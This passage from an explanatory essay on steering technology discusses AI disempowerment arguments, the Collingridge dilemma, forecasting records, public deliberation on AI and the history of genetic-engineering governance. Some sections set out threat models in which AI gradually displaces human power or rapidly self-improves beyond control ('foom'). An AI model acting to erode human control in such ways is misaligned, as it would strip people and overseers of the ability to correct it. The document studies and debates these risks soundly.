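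An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which has been a rough safeguard against harmful ideas. If AI systems wrote, chose and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading while its human followers declined. People built up resistance to spam and online propaganda slowly, and they would have less time to do so with such ideas.

Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that people would notice and organise to stop the process. Their answer is that companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The second objection is that governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. Under that policy, they argue, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer need them for revenue, so compensating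 them for lost economic power could reduce their political power.

Norway is a good counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one despite enormous revenue from it, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for taxes. Politicians also court pensioners, who do no paid work. Neither case fully answers the argument, because Norway still needs citizens to staff its police and ministries, and pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work. No state has ever done without human labour, so the evidence on both sides comes from partial cases.

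*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, challenges the argument's mechanism more directly. It points out that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, like a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But millions of people losing their incomes might strike, riot or elect governments that halted automation, and they would have the most power to do so early on. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to wear down such resistance, since a country that limited AI could fall behind one that did not.

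They do not think the outcome is inevitable. They want governments to track measures such as the share of output that AI produces, require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to support human participation. But they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their account of what people would lose if machines replaced nearly all human work is more convincing than their forecast that this will happen.

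### Where the four views part

The four views of unplanned technology disagree partly about how much anyone can foresee. Cowen thinks nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones requires telling them apart in time. Bostrom's general defence requires less foresight, but only because it would involve monitoring everyone.

They also disagree about whether people can resist strong incentives. Barnett and colleagues think restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage, while advocates of restraint point to the many abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. Kulveit and colleagues share much of the determinists' account of competition, so evidence that societies can resist competitive pressure would weaken both their warning and the case for inevitability.

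How much harm past adaptation involved is also disputed. Someone who looks at safer roads and rising incomes may conclude that societies cope well without a plan, but the Skolt Sámi families whom the snowmobile forced out of herding might have disagreed. If earlier revolutions harmed people for generations before conditions improved, repeating the past would be bad even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

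Finally, the views differ over how much time societies will have to adapt to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, while MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the most important decisions will have to be made within a few years. Slow change would remove much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry. It would be a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that people keep handing work to machines.

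## What experts and the public can foresee and decide

Experts have published technology forecasts for long enough that others can now check them. Governments and companies have also asked experts and ordinary citizens what to do about technologies that were still spreading. The results of both efforts matter to anyone who thinks societies should choose their technologies, because a badly informed choice may be no better than adjusting to a technology after it arrives.

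### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people could easily redirect it but usually know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he argued, changing the technology is usually slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

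In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. A ban would have cost little then, but nobody had measured what small amounts of lead in the air would do to a whole population. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was much stronger, but refineries and millions of engines depended on leaded petrol. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol that decade, but did not ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

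The early ignorance was partly culpable. Lead was a known poison, and workers making the additive died in 1924. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The lead industry paid for much of his research, and few independent scientists could contradict him.

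Collingridge thought societies could still have some control over technology. He advised them to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, which usually means small units, short construction times and low fixed costs. Large units may be cheaper to run, so this flexibility can cost more. He applied the test to high-rise housing, irrigation schemes, nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow fast, and they build large power stations to meet it. Customers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more, which makes the planners' assumption seem correct.

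Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, uses it as evidence against the dilemma's strongest form. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, trained organisations run them, and designers can add several layers of protection. According to the article, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, though some estimates are much higher. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone.

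The article also points out that a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. Chemists can know what a new factory process's waste will do in a river without fully understanding the process. Regulators have usually acted late even in these cases, but they have often caught up. They have had more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where its capabilities are broad and hard to define. Both are true of AI, so the record on reactors and exhaust fumes gives limited reason to expect that regulators will catch up with it.

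Other critics say that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against more powerful interests.

Robin Hanson thinks humanity can steer only slightly and that people should wait until they know more. In *Foom Update* he observes that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a tool or institution before working out how to control it, because control depends on the details. Nobody in the year 1000 could have thought very usefully about how to control cars or international courts. He therefore finds it unusual that some people work so hard on controlling future AI. He says their most common reason is "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves itself within days or weeks until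 it is more capable than everyone else combined. He considers this possible but unlikely.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that experience of managing groups of people is of little help in managing something far more intelligent. The dispute depends largely on whether people could still correct the first dangerous AI system when they saw it. Hanson noted in 2022 that the leading AI systems did essentially nothing to improve themselves. This is now out of date, because AI companies use their models in their own research, but that is still far from AI improving itself within days and without human help.

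### Judging a revolution before it happens

Better forecasts would not remove every obstacle to planning. *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (Bostrom, 2007) gives three reasons why a technological revolution is hard to judge ethically in its early stages. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human agency in bringing it about is problematic, and it changes culture, and perhaps human nature, as well as material conditions.

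Cowen's example of the printing press illustrates how hard it is to predict a technology's effects. There is also a problem of agency, because ethical advice is normally addressed to someone who can act on it. If determinists are right that rivals will continue any work one laboratory gives up, advice that is sound for humanity as a whole may be useless to any particular laboratory.

Changing values are a problem even for a planner with perfect foresight. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation before the first such birth in 1978, and it is now ordinary medicine. People may have learned that their objections were mistaken, or just got used to it. A planner in 1970 who knew that most people would come to approve of it would still have had to decide whether that future approval should count. The same question would arise if people who had grown up under constant surveillance no longer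 saw the point of privacy.

Collingridge's preference for reversible choices helps a little, because it leaves later generations free to change course. But they will decide whether to do so based on the values they hold then.

### How experts imagined the year 2000

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked mainly on defence, asked experts in 1963 and 1964 to forecast the next fifty years. RAND approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who took part, 42 were its own staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds the researchers reported the range of answers and the reasons for unusual ones, without revealing who had given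 them. This procedure, the Delphi method, was meant to keep the most senior or most persuasive person from dominating the result.

The experts' answers often converged, but they could move a long way first. The panel on scientific breakthroughs estimated when personality-altering drugs would come into wide and socially accepted use. Its median answer was 2050 in one round, 2000 in the next and 1983 in the last. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of answers, but were even less sure why the median had moved. Since it moved 67 years within months, the panel's final agreement may not show that it knew very much.

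In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) gave what he called a cursory review of the forecasts from his own study. He counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants, automated translation and central data banks among the successes. The failures included power from nuclear fusion, limited control of the weather and a crewed landing on Mars. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, the panel expected "reliable" weather forecasts between about 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

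A more careful test covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for a forecast that made no sense. A forecast passed if it averaged 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% passed. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

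The pass mark was strict. A forecast would have failed if half the judges had rated it 2 (a good prediction that came true) and the other half had rated it 3 (one that might still come true). Even so, Kahn and Wiener look badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also published 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. These are odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each item on the main list a chance above 83%. If so, at least 83 of the hundred should have come true.

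Albright found that about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded about 50%. He attributes the difference to steady trends already visible in 1967. Computing was becoming cheaper and more powerful every year, while hibernation had no comparable trend.

Later reviews partly support him. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to predict a technology's arrival too late as too early. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression that futurists judge feasibility well but often expect technologies too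 early, though its author had not made a systematic count.

Military forecasts may have fared better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) rates the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 as "respectably high". Muehlhauser is sceptical of all this research, because forecasters seldom stated their confidence and reviewers seldom had a simpler method to compare the forecasts with. Without such a comparison, a forecaster can score well by predicting only what everybody expects.

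### Devices and their effects on society

Most of these scores are for predictions of whether a device or technique would exist. Anyone planning for a technology also needs to know how people will use it, and forecasts of use have been less accurate. The RAND study is useful because its panels tried to forecast both.

| Subject | Forecast of a capability | Forecast of a social effect |
|---|---|---|
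| Birth control | Cheap and effective contraceptives would become available. They did. | World population would stay below 6 billion in 2000. It was about 6.1 billion. |
| Automation | Shops would be able to check a customer's credit directly with a bank. They can. | Unemployment caused by automation would be a very serious problem. American unemployment in 2000 was about 4%. |

Members of the population panel largely agreed that contraceptives would be available, but disagreed about how readily people would accept them. Bauman (2020) notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

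The automation panel was overconfident in its predictions about society. It expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce before libraries could automatically look up and copy documents. A third of its members foresaw social upheaval, and most of the others thought only countermeasures would prevent it. The panel considered retraining, a shorter working week and two years of compulsory education after high school. Computers took over much clerical work, but employment kept growing. A government that trusted the panel might have prepared for a crisis that had not come by 2000, though some preparations, such as retraining, would have been useful anyway.

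People who watched an invention arrive have also often misjudged its use. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* cites the economist Nathan Rosenberg's example of the telephone. Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000.

Harmful side effects can be harder still to foresee. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* explains that many inventions work before anyone understands why, which makes surprises likely. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, worked well in spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists can estimate a range of outcomes for climate change, but the article argues that they have no comparable body of theory for estimating the outcomes of AI.

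### Forecasts of AI

Experts have made large errors in both directions when forecasting AI, although Albright's results might suggest that they would forecast it well because it is partly a computing technology. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Such programs improved greatly, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists nearly a decade later.

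In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Their median estimate for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but OpenAI's ChatGPT could do it when it appeared in 2022. Their median estimate for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about 2022, but no robot did so by then.

Researchers' forecasts about AI in general have varied with the year and the wording of the question. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that by about 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047. Some respondents in the 2023 survey were instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their median date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the difference in wording moved the date by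 69 years.

People with a proven forecasting record have not predicted AI progress better than AI specialists have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so nobody can score those forecasts yet.

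Better data may not settle the debate over whether AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement is mostly about history and philosophy, specifically whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what course technologies usually follow. They conclude that the debate needs a broader idea of expertise. A computer scientist may be an expert on what a model can do but have no special knowledge of how schools or armies will use it.

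### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a public body for combining these kinds of knowledge. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the consequences of technology. Six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties, governed the office. It produced about 750 studies and usually set out options instead of recommending one.

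The Office of Technology Assessment's work on lie detectors probably had a practical effect. In 1983 the office reported little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. But lie detectors had been in use for decades, so the office was helping Congress adapt to an existing technology rather than foresee a new one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that technology assessment has rarely achieved its aim of informing collective decisions in advance. The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and easy to claim, while its harms are delayed and spread over many people.

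Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own, and ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. The office had cost roughly $20 million a year. Critics complained that its studies duplicated other work and often arrived too late for a vote. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since it published sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could revive it by funding it again.

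The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, took over part of the work. It began producing technology assessments in 2002 and in 2019 set up a larger science and technology team, which has since reported on generative AI. Members of Congress do not govern this team the way they governed the old office, so its link to voters is less direct.

### What the public wants done about AI

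The American public is much less hopeful about AI than AI experts are. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of experts, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

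In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported the same year that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or should not be built until it was proven safe.

Almost all Americans have heard of AI, but many do not recognise it. In a December 2022 Pew survey that described six everyday uses of AI, only 30% of adults identified it in all six. Their wishes can still be reasonable, since people can judge whom they trust with a technology without knowing how it works, but their limited knowledge restricts what a poll can settle. A respondent who wants "rules" has not said which rules, or what to do if another country declines to adopt them.

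### Citizens who had time to deliberate

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to fill this gap. Organisers choose people who roughly represent the population, give them balanced information and let them question experts before they answer. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, provided users know about it. This answer is more usable than general concern, but Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the result.

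Another weakness is that public deliberation can come after the main decisions. In early 2024 Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss the future of AI in Europe, but negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the European Union's AI Act. Genus and Stirling report the same complaint about public engagement in general, that it remains marginal while others make the important commitments earlier and elsewhere.

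Taiwan offers the best case for public influence on a law. In March 2024 its government invited people by text message to discuss online deception, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities, and 447 took part. They favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for fraud. Parliament passed a law imposing similar duties that July. The government was already under pressure to act against fraud and might have done much the same without the discussion. But the participants had considered a specific problem while ministers were still deciding what to do.

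A company can also let the public influence a product directly. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude.

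## Genetic engineering: fifty years of attempts at control

Since 1974, scientists, governments and consumers have tried to limit several technologies that grew out of molecular biology. Some of these attempts began long before anyone could use the technology, but embryo screening spread in the United States with hardly any attempt to limit it.

| Technology | First known use | Early attempts at control |
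|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) | 1972 | Researchers' voluntary pause, 1974 |
| Genetically modified crops | On sale in the United States from 1994 | European approval law, 1990 |
| Cloning people | None confirmed | German ban, 1990, and many others after 1997 |
| Editing embryos to make babies | 2018 | European treaty, 1997 |
| Screening embryos for traits such as height and IQ | On sale in the United States by 2025 | No national decision in the United States |
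| Mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) | None | Scientists' warning, 2024 |

### Recombinant DNA: from a telephone call to a pause

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the first controversy to a telephone call. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer workshop. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the workshop, phoned Berg to object that the virus's DNA might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the part of the work that worried them.

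In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues showed that bacteria could copy genes from other species, including a frog. Many laboratories could now make recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

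The letter had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories did this work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was yet selling anything made with it. The request also came from the leaders of the field, who were giving up their own experiments.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought restrictions unnecessary. Lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not act carefully, "there would be others who would step in", as one lawyer recalled to Michigan Public (2025).

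Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, reported the agreement that most work could go ahead if researchers matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were to wait because no existing precautions seemed good enough.

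The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For riskier work, researchers had to use a strain of bacteria so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. A spill of a billion such cells could still leave about ten survivors, so the NIH required physical barriers as well.

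The NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding grants, so it had no power over private companies. Competition also made compliance harder. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Meanwhile, scientists were testing whether their fears were justified. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign DNA. Experiments on mice then showed that bacteria carrying a virus's DNA were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

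Many people outside the laboratories did not want to leave the matter to scientists. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during these years, recalls half a decade of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which the city wrote into law in 1977. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

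### What the meeting left out

The organisers of Asilomar confined the agenda to laboratory safety. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have improved the discussion of that threat had he attended. Governments were dealing with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect only a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran a huge weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Safety rules for civilian laboratories could not have prevented that, and the treaty did not provide for inspections.

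Commercial interests were already present. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and the patents eventually earned more than $250 million. Boyer helped found Genentech, the first major company in the field, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows how the early cloning experiments produced both fear and excitement and increased the tension between safety and commerce.

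The scientists also set aside the ethics of altering people, the issue that worried much of the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, reports that many people saw recombinant DNA as the start of engineering humans, although the researchers had different aims. In 1975, the *New York Times* published the claim that the technique had brought "armies of obedient slaves" closer.

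### Whether Asilomar worked

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists foresaw a possible danger, stopped, and resumed under rules that they loosened as they learned more. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, but this is weak evidence that the rules prevented one, because later tests suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The small delay to research is stronger evidence for the admirers. The pause lasted less than a year, and Genentech and its partners had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. The NIH guidelines also fit Collingridge's preference for reversible choices.

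Critics object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided whether the experiments were safe enough. *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that the meeting's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. It warns that this may secure only the public's acquiescence. The lawyers' warning in 1975 supports this criticism, since it gave the scientists a reason to act before anyone else could.

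The Cambridge case weakens the argument that outsiders would have wrecked the science. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation enabled commercial biotechnology in the Boston area, which now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Companies could plan laboratories more easily in a city that had already debated the issue and written its rules. But the residents' panel mostly accepted what the scientists wanted, so Cambridge does not show what would have happened if the public had refused.

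The 1975 agreement at Asilomar also depended on a narrow agenda. About 150 specialists agreed on which experiments needed a sealed laboratory, but they would probably not have agreed on who should own the results or whether anyone should alter human embryos. A much broader anniversary conference met there in February 2025 and produced no joint statement, according to *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025).

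### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States made different rules for genetically modified crops before any were on sale. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate them under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, on the principle that a product's properties matter more than how it was made. In 1990 the European Community decided to require specific approval for any release of a genetically modified organism.

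These rules don't fully explain why the two diverged, because European regulators did approve modified soybeans and maize at first. But in March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first American shipments of modified soybeans arrived that autumn, when Europeans had good reason to doubt another official assurance. Shoppers also gained little from the new crops, which mainly made weeds and insects easier for farmers to control.

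Shops then acted faster than governments. The British chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and its larger rivals followed within about a year because they feared losing customers. Competition thus led shops to drop the technology, whereas determinists expect competition to spread it. Labels, which European law required from 1997 and American law did not, also contributed.

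The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules, but few European farmers took up the crops afterwards. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the cultivation of modified crops on their own territory, and more than half have done so. EU farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is in Spain. In the United States, more than 90% of maize, soybeans and cotton is modified.

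Europe has restricted genetically modified crops less where doing so would cost more. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed livestock, most of it genetically modified. Farmers can easily plant ordinary maize, but they have no cheap replacement for the imported feed. European farmers also receive subsidies and tariff protection, so they could do without a cost-saving crop and stay in business.

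Opposition in export markets also changed what Americans grow. Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seeds, dropped its herbicide-resistant wheat in 2004 after North American farmers warned that customers abroad would refuse to buy it. Poorer countries may have lost more. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Technical problems, opposition and slow approval all contributed to the delay. Lack of vitamin A still blinds and kills many children. The US National Academies found in 2016 that modified crops on the market posed no greater risk to health than conventional ones.

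Europeans did choose to restrict genetically modified crops, but through regulators, supermarkets and campaigners that nobody directed. Those restrictions are also loosening. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules for older modified crops.

### Cloning people

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning people. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty, but governments could not agree on whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans cloning a person, though several states do.

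No human cloning has been confirmed. The company Clonaid claimed a case in 2002 but never offered proof. There was fairly broad agreement against cloning humans, but demand was also weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and many cloned animals died before or soon after birth. Few people wanted a genetic copy of somebody badly enough to take such risks with a child, and most infertile couples could use ordinary fertility treatment.

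Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, which weakened the argument that primates were too difficult to clone, but there has been no known attempt to clone a person since. The bans on human cloning have held so far, but under very little pressure, so nobody knows how well they would hold if many people wanted to break them.

### Editing embryos

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. When doctors edit an adult's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. Scientists call editing an embryo heritable editing because the change can pass to all later generations.

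Chinese researchers reported the first gene editing of human embryos in April 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They did not call for a permanent ban. The same month, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, from considering applications to make such babies.

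He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although clinics already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing the virus to his child. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law.

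The case showed that broad agreement cannot stop one determined laboratory, because the editing needed only ordinary equipment and no scarce material that could be withheld. Yet the punishment and near-universal condemnation seem to have discouraged imitators, since no other scientist has credibly claimed to have produced an edited baby. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries now have laws against heritable editing.

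In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members mostly work on treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their field. This gives them a selfish, and perhaps lasting, reason to support restraint.

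Other companies see a market for embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes the startups Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift its ban.

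The technique has improved since 2018. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, sometimes including the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt describes two new studies that used base editing, which is much more precise and changes a single letter of DNA. Most scientists still think it is too early to make babies this way. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

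The medical need for embryo editing is smaller than the number of people with inherited diseases suggests. Tie says hundreds of millions of people have such diseases, but a couple can often create several embryos, test them and use one without the harmful gene. If one parent carries a single copy of a gene that causes disease, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so with five embryos, the chance that at least one is unaffected is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

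Testing does not work for everyone. NPR interviewed a couple who went through several rounds of treatment, obtained one healthy embryo and then lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin. Such couples are a small market for an expensive technology. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects that the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies for her own company. If Urnov is right about the others, demand could be much larger than medicine alone would create, and the bans would come under more pressure than the bans on cloning have.

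### Choosing embryos

Parents can already select embryos for some of the traits that people fear others will engineer. Doctors began testing embryos around 1990 to help families avoid severe inherited diseases. Companies later added scores that combine the small effects of thousands of genes, first to estimate the risk of common diseases and then to predict traits. NPR mentions in passing that some companies now screen embryos for IQ and height.

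No American summit, moratorium or act of Congress dealt with this change. American professional bodies have criticised the newer tests as unproven, but no federal agency decides which traits parents may choose. Britain, by contrast, lets clinics select embryos only against serious conditions that its fertility regulator has approved.

Embryo screening spread in small steps that were each easy to accept. It does not alter DNA, and clinics were already removing cells from embryos to look for disease, so a company only had to analyse the same sample further. The buyers are parents making a private decision, which democratic governments are reluctant to interfere in. Bill Joy warned of this kind of gradual advance, though he was thinking of catastrophes.

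The effect of selecting embryos for IQ may be too small to deserve a national decision. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 2.5 points over the average embryo. If the scores follow a normal distribution, doubling the number of embryos from five to ten increases the expected gain by only about a third. Some companies claim better results, but it will be many years before anyone can check how the children turn out.

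Better predictions would increase the gain from selecting embryos, and if scientists learned to grow eggs from skin cells, parents might choose among hundreds. By then clinics and customers would have an interest in keeping the market open. Regulation is easiest now because the tests are still weak, although their weakness also makes it seem unnecessary.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some are useful in medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

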